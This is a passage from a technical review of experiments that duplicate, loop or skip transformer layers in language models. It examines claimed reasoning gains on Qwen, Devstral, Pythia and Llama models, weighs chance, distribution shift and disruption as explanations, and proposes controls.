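
### Searching Qwen3.5-27B

The second post, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, tests whether the method works on a newer model with 64 layers. The best single block in the scan was (24, 35). Repeating its 11 layers raised the arithmetic score by 0.12 and the EQ-Bench score by 0.09.

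Ng then used a beam search to look for combinations of blocks, keeping the 24 best arrangements at each stage and trying to add another block to each. Ng measured 3,024 candidates this way. The highest-scoring one repeated four blocks, with 31 extra layer applications, and the two gains added up to 0.240. The single block had already reached 0.210 with 11 extra applications. Ng also trained a statistical model on 4,643 measured arrangements, used it to rank two million new ones, and tested the top 100.

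All of these searches used the 16-item tests. For the final comparison, Ng wrote 120 arithmetic questions (60 square roots, 30 multiplications and 30 cube roots) and took 139 scenarios from EQ-Bench. Ng retested 397 of the best arrangements on these larger sets. For all but four, another arrangement scored higher without adding more layers.

| Layers repeated | Extra layer applications | Extra computation | Arithmetic | EQ-Bench |
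|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1 | 1.6% | +0.0179 | +0.0945 |
| 31–33 | 3 | 4.7% | +0.0207 | +0.0972 |
| 30–34 | 5 | 7.8% | +0.0279 | +0.0979 |
| 26–33 | 8 | 12.5% | +0.0279 | +0.1009 |

All four are single blocks in the middle of the stack, and none of the combinations made the list. The arithmetic gains are much smaller than in the searches. Part of the drop probably comes from selection, since the highest of several thousand noisy scores will include some lucky ones. The new questions also have a different mix of operations, so the two sets of gains aren't directly comparable.

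Qwen3.5-27B's remaining improvement is mostly in judging emotions. Its arithmetic score rose by 0.028, or about three questions out of 120, so the model provides weaker evidence than Qwen2-72B that repeating layers adds reasoning.

### Are the blocks indivisible?

Ng argues that training creates circuits that work only as a whole. In the announcement, dnhkng wrote that duplicating a single layer does nothing and that only blocks of about seven layers help. The second post compares repeating one layer to repeating one step of a seven-step recipe.

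The larger tests in the same post don't support this. Repeating layer 33 alone raised the EQ-Bench score by 0.0945, which is 94% of the best gain (0.1009), with one-eighth as many extra layers. On arithmetic it gave 64% of the best gain, but the remaining 0.01 is about one question in 120.

On the 16-scenario test, by contrast, the layers had seemed to help much only when repeated together. Ng had repeated each layer of the model between two and eight times, and no single-layer arrangement raised the EQ-Bench score by more than 0.0131. The five-layer block (29, 34) raised it by 0.0975. This difference nearly disappeared on 139 scenarios, so it was probably due more to the small test than to the model.

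*LLM Neuroanatomy II* nevertheless describes the result as what the circuit hypothesis predicts, a small core around layers 30 to 34 with neighbouring layers that help a little. A simpler reading is that repeating layer 33 produces most of the gain, since all four final arrangements include it. Repeating only layers 26 to 32 would test this directly. If the gain disappeared, those layers would be contributing little on their own.

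Other scans have also found useful single layers. *One Layer, +12%*, a hobbyist's blog post about a small model, reports a 12% gain from repeating one layer. The scan tested 667 configurations, the number Ng's procedure gives for a 36-layer model. These results don't rule out larger units in other models. Qwen2-72B may well need all seven of its repeated layers, but Ng's evidence for that comes from the original 16-item tests.

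### Predicting which block to repeat

A full scan of a large model takes many hours. *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) proposes a method for finding promising blocks in under five minutes without a graphics processor. The method runs 10 to 50 texts through the unmodified model and measures how each layer changes the hidden state.

The method gives each candidate block two scores. The first looks for layers whose changes are of similar size:

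$$S_{\text{stability}} = 1.5\,z_{\text{gradient}} + z_{\text{growth}} + t_{\text{transition}} + 0.5\,z_{\text{rank}}$$

Each $z$ compares the block with the rest of the model, in standard deviations. If successive layers change the state by 40, 12, 5, 4.9 and 5 units, the differences between neighbours are 28, 7, 0.1 and 0.1, so the last three layers score well on $z_{\text{gradient}}$. The growth term gives higher scores to blocks where variance grows at a typical rate. The transition term raises the score if the layers just before the block made much larger changes, and the rank term measures how many different directions the changes take.

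The second score looks for large and variable changes:

$$S_{\text{anomaly}} = z_{\text{change}} + z_{\text{sim}} + z_{\text{var}} + z_{\text{rank}}$$

This score rises when a block changes the state a lot, leaves it less similar to the input, and behaves differently from one text to the next. The method rescales both scores to a range of 0 to 1 and ranks each block by the higher of the two.

In all nine models tested, the first score picked a block in roughly the first quarter of the stack and the second picked one near the top. Panuganti calls these stability circuits and magnitude circuits. The pattern is not very surprising, because hidden states usually change most in the first and last layers, and the transition bonus rewards blocks just above those first layers. One supporting figure can't be right as stated. Panuganti reports that layer 38 of Phi-4 changes the state 238 times as much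 as the model-wide average, but in a 40-layer model, one layer's change can be at most 40 times the average.

Panuganti checked the predictions by duplicating layers in two models and comparing a third with an earlier scan:

- In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeating layers 3 to 5 kept the score on a reasoning test at 100% and improved both arithmetic and emotional judgement. None of the other nine blocks tested did all three.
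- In Mistral-7B-Instruct, repeating layers 2 to 4 raised the reasoning score from 29.4% to 70.6%, the largest gain among 12 blocks. Extending the block to layer 6 lowered the score to slightly below where it started.
- In Phi-4, the stability score ranked the best known block, layers 6 to 10, sixth out of 114.

The paper's own list of predictions gives different blocks. For Qwen2.5-7B, it gives layers 6 to 10, which don't overlap with the block that worked. It gives layers 3 to 5 for Mistral and 5 to 9 for Phi-4, each one layer away from the successful block. The scans of Qwen and Mistral moved the start of the block five layers at a time, so they never tested the listed blocks. The list may refer to the base version of Qwen, but that would be hard to reconcile with Panuganti's finding that further training leaves the locations unchanged.

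The paper also reports that shifting a block by a single layer removes the benefit or turns it into a loss, yet it counts a prediction as correct if it is within two layers of the best block. If a one-layer shift does ruin the effect, that tolerance is too loose, because four of the five starting points it allows are failures.

Panuganti's own scans moved in steps of five layers, so they couldn't test one-layer shifts. The nearest comparison in Qwen was layers 8 to 10, where the reasoning score fell from 100% to 94.1%. All the scores quoted for this reasoning test are multiples of 1/17, so it probably had 17 questions and the fall was one wrong answer. Mistral's gain would be seven questions, which is harder to explain by chance.

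The method also may not detect anything specific to reasoning. In a small Qwen model, the predicted block started at the same layer whether the texts contained only reasoning problems, only general writing or a mixture. Panuganti takes this as a sign of robustness, but it may instead mean that the score measures a general feature of the model's early layers. Repeating those layers might still be useful.

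### A replication on Devstral

Some of the claims about sharp boundaries come from the programmer xlayn (2026), in *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, who applied Ng's method to other models. Repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B gave these results, with 50 questions per test:

| Test | Before | After | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH logical deduction | 0.22 | 0.76 | 11 → 38 |
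| GSM8K, strict scoring | 0.48 | 0.64 | 24 → 32 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 36 → 39 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the jump in logical deduction, even with 50 questions. But the original score of 22% is oddly low. The task is to work out the order of a few objects from a list of clues, and guessing would score about 20% if there were five options. A model that solves half of a set of school mathematics problems should do better, so the unmodified version may have been giving answers in a format the scoring program couldn't parse. Strict scoring on GSM8K also requires a particular answer format. Reading the answers by hand, or using a more lenient scorer, would show how much of the improvement was in reasoning.

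xlayn describes the useful blocks as indivisible units of three or four layers and says that the effect disappears or reverses if the block moves by one layer. The announcement gives no scores for the shifted blocks. It also reports that running a block twice helped mathematics while running it three times helped emotional judgement, which could mean that repetition has distinct modes or that the ranking of similar variants is unstable on small tests.

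### Duplicating attention layers

Eyal and colleagues ran a more systematic test on four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They duplicated one attention layer at a time, placed the copies directly after the original, and measured the effect on ten tasks from the BigBench collection, including logical deduction, cause and effect, and finding the odd word out. They scored the models using the probabilities of the listed answers, so longer output couldn't raise the score.

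Adding one extra copy of a layer in the first tenth of the stack raised scores by an average of 8.8%. This is again a relative figure, so a score of 0.25 would rise to about 0.27. Copying middle layers had mixed effects, and copying late ones mostly lowered scores. In brief checks on two larger models, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, duplicating the first layer raised scores by an average of 8.4% and 6.8%, respectively.

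The benefit levelled off quickly. On the odd-word task, Pythia 160M improved by 7% with one extra copy of the first layer, 18% with two and 22% with four. Elsewhere, the same paper reports that one extra copy raised the model's score on this task from 0.25 to 0.34, which is 9 points or 36%, so the exact size of the gain is unclear. Some of the tests were also small. On a task about shared parts of words, a rise from 0.38 to 0.44 amounts to three more correct answers out of 50.

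In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small network to mix the two outputs,

$$h = w\,h_{\text{copy}} + (1-w)\,h_{\text{original}},$$

where $w$ lies between 0 and 1. The rest of the model stayed fixed, apart from a new output layer for the task. On two sets of questions about short passages, the trained network set $w$ close to 1 for the earliest layers and much lower for deeper ones. With this mixing, duplication never reduced performance. That is unsurprising because the network can ignore a harmful copy, but its preference for early layers is useful evidence that doesn't depend on choosing the best result from a scan. The answers were in the passages, however, so this experiment is more about reading than about multi-step reasoning.

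### Choosing layers for each question

Ng, xlayn and Eyal each applied the same change to every input. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) lets the arrangement of layers differ for each question. Its search starts from the normal order and skips one to four layers or repeats a block of one to four layers up to four times. It then runs the model, checks whether the answer is right, and uses the result to decide what to try next.

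The rule for choosing the next arrangement $P$ favours the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(P)}{v(P)} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln V}{v(P)}} - \lambda\,\frac{|P|}{N},$$

where $Q(P)$ is the total reward so far, $v(P)$ is the number of times the search has visited $P$, and $V$ is the total number of trials. The first term favours arrangements that have worked, the second those that the search has rarely tried, and the third shorter ones, with $|P|$ as the number of layer applications and $N$ as the model's usual number.

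After 200 trials per question, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 12.4% to 47.8% on the hardest level of DART-Math, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty. A 3-billion-parameter Llama's score rose from 27.8% to 95.8% on ARC-Easy.

But the search uses the correct answer, so these figures measure how often at least one arrangement produces it, not how well a model would do in practice. On a question with four options, a dozen independent guesses would include the right one 97% of the time. All six models in the study reached exactly 95.8% on ARC-Easy, from starting scores between 24.8% and 76.0%, which looks more like the limit of the search than a property of the models. The DART-Math results are also upper bounds, but they are more informative because the answers are harder to guess.

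A year later, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, tested a version that doesn't see the answer. They trained a small network to read a question and decide which segments of up to four layers the model should skip, run once or run twice. The training examples came from successful searches. On new DART-Math questions, the network changed the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as follows:

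| Difficulty | Normal order | Chosen arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 51.1% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 30.6% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 29.9% | 32.7% |
| 4 | 27.1% | 29.7% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 26.9% |

For the same model, the search with access to the answers had raised accuracy at the easiest level by 47 points. The network's gain of 3.5 points is a much better guide to what choosing layers can achieve. Although the network had learned only from DART-Math, it also raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 59.1% to 63.8%.

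The benefit is larger than extra attempts alone would give. When the researchers allowed five attempts and gave credit if any was right, five different arrangements solved an average of 51.2% of the problems, compared with 43.8% for five random samples from the unmodified model.

The searches also give evidence about the units' size. In the 2026 study, 57.7% of the segments in successful arrangements were single layers, and most of those that repeated did so only once. This fits poorly with the idea of indivisible seven-layer circuits. But the 2025 search could repeat at most four layers as a block, so it had limited ability to find longer circuits.

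In the 2025 study, arrangements that corrected a wrong answer used fewer layer applications on average than the full model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaving out a layer that pushed the model towards the wrong answer, rather than from extra computation.

### Early, middle or late layers

| Study | Model | Layers repeated | Position in the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Qwen2-72B | 45–51 of 80 | 56–65% |
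| Ng | Qwen3.5-27B | 26–33 of 64 | 41–53% |
| xlayn | Devstral-24B | 12–14 of 40 | 30–38% |
| xlayn | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7–9 of 64 | 11–16% |
| Panuganti | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3–5 of 28 | 11–21% |
| Panuganti | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2–4 of 32 | 6–16% |
| Eyal and colleagues | Pythia, 70M–1B | One early attention layer | 0–10% |

Three sets of experiments other than Ng's found gains from repeating early layers. In a third post, *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (2026), Ng states that repetition works only in the middle of the stack and that repeating early or late layers breaks the model, which is wrong as a general rule about early layers. Ng's own single-layer sweep of Qwen3.5-27B is also a partial exception, since its largest arithmetic gain came from running layer 10 of 64 three times.

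The evidence against repeating late layers is more consistent. Eyal and colleagues found that copying them usually made models worse. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, repeating layers 23 to 25 kept the reasoning score at 100% but cut the arithmetic score by 33%. Repeating the late block that Panuganti highlights in Phi-4 improved reasoning but also lowered arithmetic performance. The main evidence for repeating late layers is the 2025 search by Li and colleagues, in which the smaller base models repeated late layers more than others. That search chose a different arrangement of layers for each question and could skip other layers to compensate.

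The choice between early and middle layers is harder to settle because the studies repeated different things and used different tests. Both can work in the same model. In Mistral, repeating the early block raised the score by the equivalent of seven questions out of 17, and repeating layers 17 to 19, just above the middle, came second with a gain of five. A difference of two questions is too small to show that the early block is better.

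Repeating an early block could help a model even if no reasoning happens there. A second pass through layers that combine word pieces and identify names could give later layers a clearer version of the question. Repeating Ng's middle blocks improved emotional judgement more reliably than arithmetic in Qwen3.5-27B, so those blocks may do something more general than reasoning.

### Small or large models

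Panuganti concludes that repeating layers helps models with up to about 3 billion parameters and harms those with 7 billion or more. The evidence comes from 250 questions, 100 from GSM8K and 150 from three BBH tasks.

| Model | Before | After | Change in correct answers out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
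| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Only a few of these changes are large, and the baselines are strange because the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 10 points higher than the two larger Qwen models. The scoring program searched the generated text for the expected answer, so differences in how the models present their answers may explain part of that gap, and perhaps some of the changes after repetition.

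Mistral gave 14 fewer correct answers on this set, even though repeating an early block had raised its score on the reasoning test by 41 percentage points. Panuganti suggests that repetition helps specific reasoning skills while disrupting others, such as following instructions. The fall on IFEval in Qwen2-72B fits that explanation, but repetition may not have improved Mistral's reasoning at all, since the gain appeared on 17 questions and reversed on 250.

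Ng reports gains at 27 and 72 billion parameters and xlayn at 24 and 32 billion, all sizes that the rule would wrongly exclude. Panuganti didn't test any models between 20 and 32 billion. Eyal and colleagues found gains at 7 and 8 billion, where the rule predicts losses. The largest models in these studies also had the most thorough searches. Ng tried thousands of arrangements and kept the best, while Panuganti's size comparison used early blocks of the kind that CircuitProbe predicts. That comparison may show only that early blocks are a poor choice in some 7-billion-parameter models. Separating the effect of size from that of search effort would require scanning every block in several sizes of one model family, then comparing the best block from each on questions not used in the search.

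## Why running layers twice can help: explanations and controls

Repeating a block sometimes raises a model's score, but several very different mechanisms could cause this. Ng and Panuganti think the block contains a circuit that performs a complete reasoning operation, so a second pass performs it again. Panuganti speculates that training places related steps in neighbouring layers because unrelated layers between them would interfere. There are at least four other explanations.

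| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| A complete circuit runs again | The layers must repeat together and in order, and moving the block's edges removes the gain |
| The hidden state gets a little more refinement | Small extra steps help, many nearby blocks work, and the gain levels off after a few passes |
| The layers change so little that repetition is harmless | Scores stay close to the original, with small gains and losses |
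| Repetition disrupts something that was hurting performance | Skipping or weakening the same layers helps too |
| The best of many variants won by chance | The gain shrinks or disappears on new questions |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, if repeating layers is harmless, that would explain why a model still works afterwards, but an improvement would need another explanation.

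### How much chance could explain

Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 16 right-or-wrong questions right, and repeating a block makes it neither better nor worse. The standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{16}} = 0.125.$$

A full scan of an 80-layer model covers 3,241 variants. If their scores were independent, the best variant should score about 3.4 standard errors above the average, an apparent gain of about 0.43. It would most likely answer 14 or 15 questions correctly instead of 8.

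Ng's scans are less prone to luck than this. Neighbouring blocks share most of their layers, so their scores rise and fall together. But even if the scan amounted to only 100 independent tries, the best would be expected to gain about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.31, by luck. All variants also answer the same questions, so luck affects only the answers that repetition changes. If each variant changed four answers at random, none could gain more than 0.25, but one in 16 would gain that much. Partial credit reduces the swings further because a near miss loses only part of a point. Ng's best single block in Qwen3.5-27B gained 0.12 on arithmetic and 0.09 on EQ-Bench, so luck could account for much of either gain.

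Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, ran into this problem when they searched for the best four-layer block to loop in two small Qwen3 models. They ranked blocks by their average score on 16 benchmarks, then checked the winners on about 14,000 MMLU questions. Looping layers 8 to 11 of the 0.6-billion-parameter model raised the average by 1.33 points in the search but lowered the MMLU score by 1.21. For layers 7 to 10 of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.92 and the loss was 1.38. The researchers dropped both blocks, but because they had used MMLU to decide which blocks to report, it was no longer a fully independent test of the ones they kept.

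The usual way to check whether an improvement is due to chance is to test the model on a held-out benchmark. Ng's results for Qwen2-72B on the six leaderboard tests make it unlikely that the repeated block merely suited 32 particular test items. They don't show why repeating the block helped, or that this block is better than others nearby, which would require running some of those on the leaderboard tests too.

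For Qwen3.5-27B, Ng used the larger question sets both to choose the final four arrangements and to measure them, so selection can still inflate their gains. With 120 arithmetic questions, the standard error is about 0.03 to 0.05 for accuracies between 50% and 90%, so a gain of 0.028 could easily be luck. The gain in judging emotions is more convincing because repeating five-layer blocks in the same region raised scores by about 0.098 on both the 16-scenario and 139-scenario sets.

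Gains tend to be small when researchers choose which layers to repeat without looking at benchmark scores. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, picked layers to repeat in Qwen3-8B by how well the altered model predicted held-out reasoning text. Accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500, but neither change was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.74). Chen and colleagues chose a block to repeat in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in advance, then tested the altered model on 19 tasks. Scores improved on only eight, by at most 1.14 points.

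### What happens when a state goes back

When a block of layers runs a second time, its first layer receives the output of its last layer. This is a distribution shift, because it never happened in training. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* argues that the middle layers tolerate the shift because their inputs and outputs have similar distributions, while early and late layers convert between formats.

Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, found that the mismatch can greatly reduce accuracy. They tested each block of Gemma 2 2B with a loop count of 3 on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The original model scored 68.75%, and all the looped versions scored lower, some close to chance.

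They then tried to keep the state near familiar territory by averaging it with earlier states:

$$\hat{h}^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{i=0}^{t} h^{(i)}$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the state from an ordinary run, $h^{(i)}$ is the output of loop step $i$, and the next step starts from the average $\hat{h}^{(t)}$. Of two other versions, one mixed the latest state with $h^{(0)}$ in a fixed proportion, and the other gave more weight to states with a larger dot product with $h^{(0)}$.

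The researchers used WinoGrande to choose one block of layers per model, then used the same block on five other benchmarks. The chosen blocks were all roughly 40 to 60% of the way up the stack. In Gemma 2 2B, the best block was layers 10 to 13. As a control, they replaced the change the loop made with random noise of the same size. Each cell below gives the change in score in percentage points with simple averaging, the change with noise, and the standard error of the original score in brackets.

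| Benchmark | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | +0.78, −0.24 (1.30) | +0.08, 0.00 (1.18) | +0.48, −0.23 (1.20) |
| ARC-Easy | −0.29, −0.46 (0.82) | 0.00, 0.00 (0.67) | −0.38, −0.12 (0.85) |
| ARC-Challenge | +0.59, −0.17 (1.46) | +0.34, −0.26 (1.37) | −0.09, −0.09 (1.43) |
| GSM8K | +0.98, −0.23 (1.19) | +0.06, −0.13 (1.28) | not reported |
| HellaSwag | +0.19, −0.01 (0.43) | +0.12, +0.01 (0.38) | +0.16, 0.00 (0.38) |
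| MMLU | +0.56, +0.04 (3.57) | +0.25, +0.03 (3.11) | −0.55, −0.76 (3.47) |

Every gain from simple averaging was smaller than one standard error. The largest gain from any of the three methods was 1.36 points (about 18 problems), from the fixed mixture on GSM8K in Gemma 2 2B. That is only slightly more than one standard error.

These standard errors are too large for a before-and-after comparison, because both versions answered the same questions. The uncertainty in the gain depends on how many answers changed. Gemma 2 2B gained about 10 questions on WinoGrande. That would be two standard errors if 25 answers changed, but only one if 100 did. Lys and colleagues don't report how many changed.

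The pattern across benchmarks is slightly better evidence. Leaving out WinoGrande, the two Gemma models improved in eight of ten comparisons, got worse in one and stayed the same in one. If gains and losses were equally likely and independent, at least eight gains in the nine comparisons that changed would occur about 2% of the time. Llama got worse in three of its four comparisons, so the effect doesn't seem to be general.

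Adding noise never raised a score by more than 0.04 points, which suggests that a random change of the same size isn't enough to explain the benefit of repeating layers. But noise is a fairly weak control. A random vector with thousands of dimensions points mostly in directions that have little effect on later layers, while anything a block adds is likely to point in directions that do affect them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the second pass added new information about the question.

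These results don't directly contradict Ng's, because Ng usually ran a block only twice, and the number of passes seems to matter a lot. Chen and colleagues found that four plain passes through a middle block lowered the average score of a small Qwen3 model by 10.2 points. One of their tables shows a gain of 0.51 for two plain passes in Qwen3-1.7B, but they write elsewhere that accuracy falls steadily as plain passes are added.

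When Chen and colleagues rescaled the state to a fixed length after each pass, three undamped passes in Qwen3-1.7B still scored only 43.1%, compared with 55.6% for the original model. Growing state length therefore can't explain all of the damage, and the states must also have been pointing in unfamiliar directions.

How a model was built affects how well it tolerates repetition. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares an ordinary model with "grown" models, which start with few layers and gain more during training by copying existing ones. Repeating four middle layers as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task, although they had never been trained with a loop. The ordinary model rarely benefited. This fits the idea that repetition works best when a block's output resembles the inputs it was trained on. Copied layers begin with the same weights, so they probably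 remain more compatible with each other.

### Further refinement

Lys and colleagues interpret their gains as further refinement of the model's prediction. Chen and colleagues formalize this idea. If a block $g$ turns a state $x$ into $g(x)$, it adds $F(x) = g(x) - x$. They treat an ordinary pass as one large step along a smooth path and replace it with $K$ damped passes that each add only $F(x)/K$ to the current state $x$.

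For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and $F(x) = 1 - 0.4x$. An ordinary pass ends at 1. Two plain passes end at $1 + 0.6 = 1.6$, while two half-steps end at $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$. The exact path ends at about 0.82, so the half-steps follow it more closely than the single ordinary pass. The half-steps also end much closer to 1, the value later layers would normally receive, than the two plain passes do.

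It isn't clear, though, why following the path more closely should improve the answers. The later layers were trained to work with the result of the large step, even if that result approximates the path poorly. If accuracy along the path mattered most, more precise methods should do better still. Chen and colleagues tried three standard ones (the midpoint method, Heun's method and fourth-order Runge–Kutta), and all three scored 0.65 to 0.92 points below the simple half-steps. They also scored below the original model. The researchers conclude that the block doesn't behave like the smooth system these methods assume.

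The small steps may therefore work mostly because they limit the distribution shift. Repeating layers may still produce refinement in a looser sense, which is consistent with how the gains level off. In the grown models, the first repeat brought most of the improvement, a second usually brought the best score, and further repeats often lowered the score.

### Does the whole block have to run again?

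One way to test the complete-circuit explanation is to repeat the layers in a different order. Running layers 2 to 4 twice as a block gives 2, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4, while repeating each layer in place gives 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. Both use the same number of layer applications, but layer 2 receives layer 4's output only in the first. In the second, a multi-step computation can't start again from the beginning, and a late result can't reach earlier layers as it does in back-patching.

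Chen and colleagues found that repeating a whole block and repeating each layer in place worked about equally well in ordinary dense models. With two half-steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 56.1% when the block repeated and 56.3% when each layer repeated in place, compared with 55.6% originally. These differences are too small to rank the methods. But these results, like the gain from repeating layer 33 alone in Qwen3.5-27B, don't suggest that a complete circuit has to run again.

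The order matters much more in a model trained to loop. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) compares the two arrangements on problems that require longer reasoning. Extra passes through layers 9 to 17 as a block raised accuracy by 8.7 points, while repeating each layer in place raised it by only 0.8 to 1.7 points in all eight versions tested. In some of those versions the state moved 3.0 or 6.8 times as far as in a single pass, compared with 1.5 times for the block, so more movement can't explain the block's advantage. Looping layers 10 to 16 instead made no significant difference, so the block didn't need precise edges. These results show that training can produce a block whose layers work best when they repeat together, but not that ordinary training does so.

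A second pass may also just add the same thing again. *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026), a blog post on Ng's method, points out that when a block changes the state only slightly, it sees nearly the same input on both passes. Its two additions are then almost equal:

$$x + F(x) + F(x + F(x)) \approx x + 2F(x)$$

If so, repeating the block increases its contribution relative to the rest of the residual stream. That could change which of two candidate answers the model gives, even though the block has computed nothing new.

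### Gains from disruption

Repetition could also help by weakening something harmful, such as overconfidence. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, gives its guess a probability of 99%, and is right 80% of the time. Its average prediction loss is 0.93. If repetition lowers the probability to 80% without changing any guesses, the loss falls to 0.50 but accuracy stays at 80%.

Sukthanker and Cameron found that many loops improved their models' text prediction by flattening the output probabilities. They corrected for this by dividing each version's logits by the constant, called a temperature, that gave the lowest loss on validation text, which makes comparisons between versions much fairer.

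Repeating layers may also help by correcting a bad habit in how the model answers. Small reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the token limit and never give an answer. A 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 44% on two mathematics benchmarks, and a version trained with a loop scored 48%. Making the ordinary model stop and answer before the limit raised its score to 54%. When both models had to stop in time and the ordinary one made the best use of the same computation, the looped version still led by 2.5 points. The loop therefore did more than help the model finish, but comparing it only with the original model would have given a misleading measure of that extra benefit.

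The shorter arrangements that Li and colleagues found are also consistent with the disruption explanation. If skipping a layer can fix a mistake by removing that layer's harmful contribution, repeating a different layer might fix it by outweighing that contribution.

### A shared format across languages

Ng's main evidence that the middle layers reason comes from comparing translations. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng gave Qwen3.5-27B a fact about photosynthesis and a line of poetry about the moon, each in English and Chinese, and compared the average hidden states layer by layer. The mean cosine similarity was 0.920 for translations of the same text, 0.882 for different texts in the same language, and 0.835 for different texts in different languages.

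Ng then subtracted the mean state of the four texts at each layer. Texts in the same language were more alike in layers 0 to 5, translations were more alike in roughly layers 10 to 50, and the states became specific to a language again near the end. Ng calls these phases encoding, reasoning and decoding.

Subtracting the mean exaggerates the contrast when there are only four texts, because the four remainders must add up to zero. If each translation matches its original perfectly, the two remainders for the fact are exactly opposite to the two for the poem, with a similarity of −1, even if the fact and the poem differed only slightly before the subtraction. The informative result is that the texts pair up by content rather than by language.

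In a third post, on the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, Ng extends the comparison to eight languages and eight topics in five models, and reaches the same conclusion about the middle layers. The larger design reduces the problem with centring. If all translations matched and the topics' remainders were equally long, the average similarity between different topics would be −1/7, or about −0.14, rather than −1.

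The idea of a shared representation predates these posts. MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* describes a study by Wu and collaborators, who built on hints that models trained mainly on English use English internally when processing other languages. Using the logit lens, they found that Llama 3's hidden states were often closest to English words even when the input was Chinese, arithmetic or computer code. They could also steer the model's behaviour on such inputs by intervening with English.

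### From a shared format to reasoning

There is fairly good evidence that the middle layers represent a text and its translations similarly, but this doesn't show that those layers reason. Ng's four texts contained no problem to solve, and the model still showed the three phases. Detecting that two sentences are about photosynthesis would be enough to make their states similar.

*Similarity of neural networks representations* gives a more direct reason for caution. It uses linear CKA, a centred similarity measure, to compare which tokens different layers of Qwen3.6-27B represent as similar. Layers 17 to 55 of 64 formed a broad region of high similarity. The pattern was almost identical for school mathematics and philosophy questions (correlation above 0.97). The post calls layers 19 to 49 a "reasoning module", but it found them by grouping similar layers, a method that would work equally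 well if those layers did something other than reasoning.

High similarity between layers could mean that they do very little. A layer that returned its input unchanged would have a perfect similarity score and be safe to repeat. The shared format is therefore better evidence that a middle block can be repeated with little damage than that it performs a reasoning step.

It also doesn't fully predict where repetition helps. The region of high agreement covers more than half the stack, while Ng's final blocks in the closely related Qwen3.5-27B lie between layers 26 and 34. And it doesn't explain the gains that other researchers found from repeating early layers.

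### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiments would change one aspect of repetition at a time and measure the result on questions that were not used to choose which layers to repeat.

| Control | What a similar gain would suggest |
|---|---|
| Repeat random blocks of the same length at nearby depths | The chosen block isn't special |
| Shuffle the block's layers on the second pass | The gain doesn't depend on an ordered sequence of steps |
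| Double what the block adds, without a second pass | Repetition mainly amplifies the first result |
| Add what a second pass contributed on a different question | The extra contribution isn't specific to the problem |
| Skip the block or reduce what it adds | The block was doing some harm |
| Adjust the original model's temperature, stopping rule or answer format | Repetition changed how the model answers |

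Researchers should also report how many answers went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong, since a small net gain can hide many changes in both directions. Testing a second set of questions with the same format and arithmetic, but fewer steps to combine, would show whether the benefit grows with the amount of reasoning.

A block could pass all these tests and still be improving something other than a reasoning step. A more direct test would use the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. After the first pass, the researcher would add a vector $d$ that changes the represented state from Texas to California, run the block again, and then subtract $d$ from the result, so that the layers above receive only the block's response to the change and not the change itself. If the model then favoured Sacramento, the second pass must have used the state to help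 find the capital.

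## How hidden states move when a model is trained to loop

Training a model to loop removes the distribution shift that repetition causes in a finished model, at least for the number of passes used in training, because the weights adapt to taking the block's own output as input. The hidden state might then stop changing, circle, or keep moving in one direction. Blayney and colleagues tracked it for up to 128 passes in four looped models.

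### A fixed point for every layer

Suppose a block has two layers and the hidden state is a single number. Layer 1 turns $x$ into $0.5x + 1$, and layer 2 turns $y$ into $0.5y + 2.5$. Starting from 0, the state moves like this:

| Pass | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2.875 | 3.94 |
| Limit | 3 | 4 |

The whole block has a fixed point at 4, since a pass that starts at 4 also ends at 4. But the state still moves within each pass, because layer 1 lowers it to 3 and layer 2 raises it back to 4.

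The same holds for any block. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the layers and $x^*$ is a fixed point of the block, then $B_2(B_1(x^*)) = x^*$. Applying $B_1$ to both sides and writing $y^*$ for $B_1(x^*)$ gives

$$B_1(B_2(y^*)) = y^*.$$

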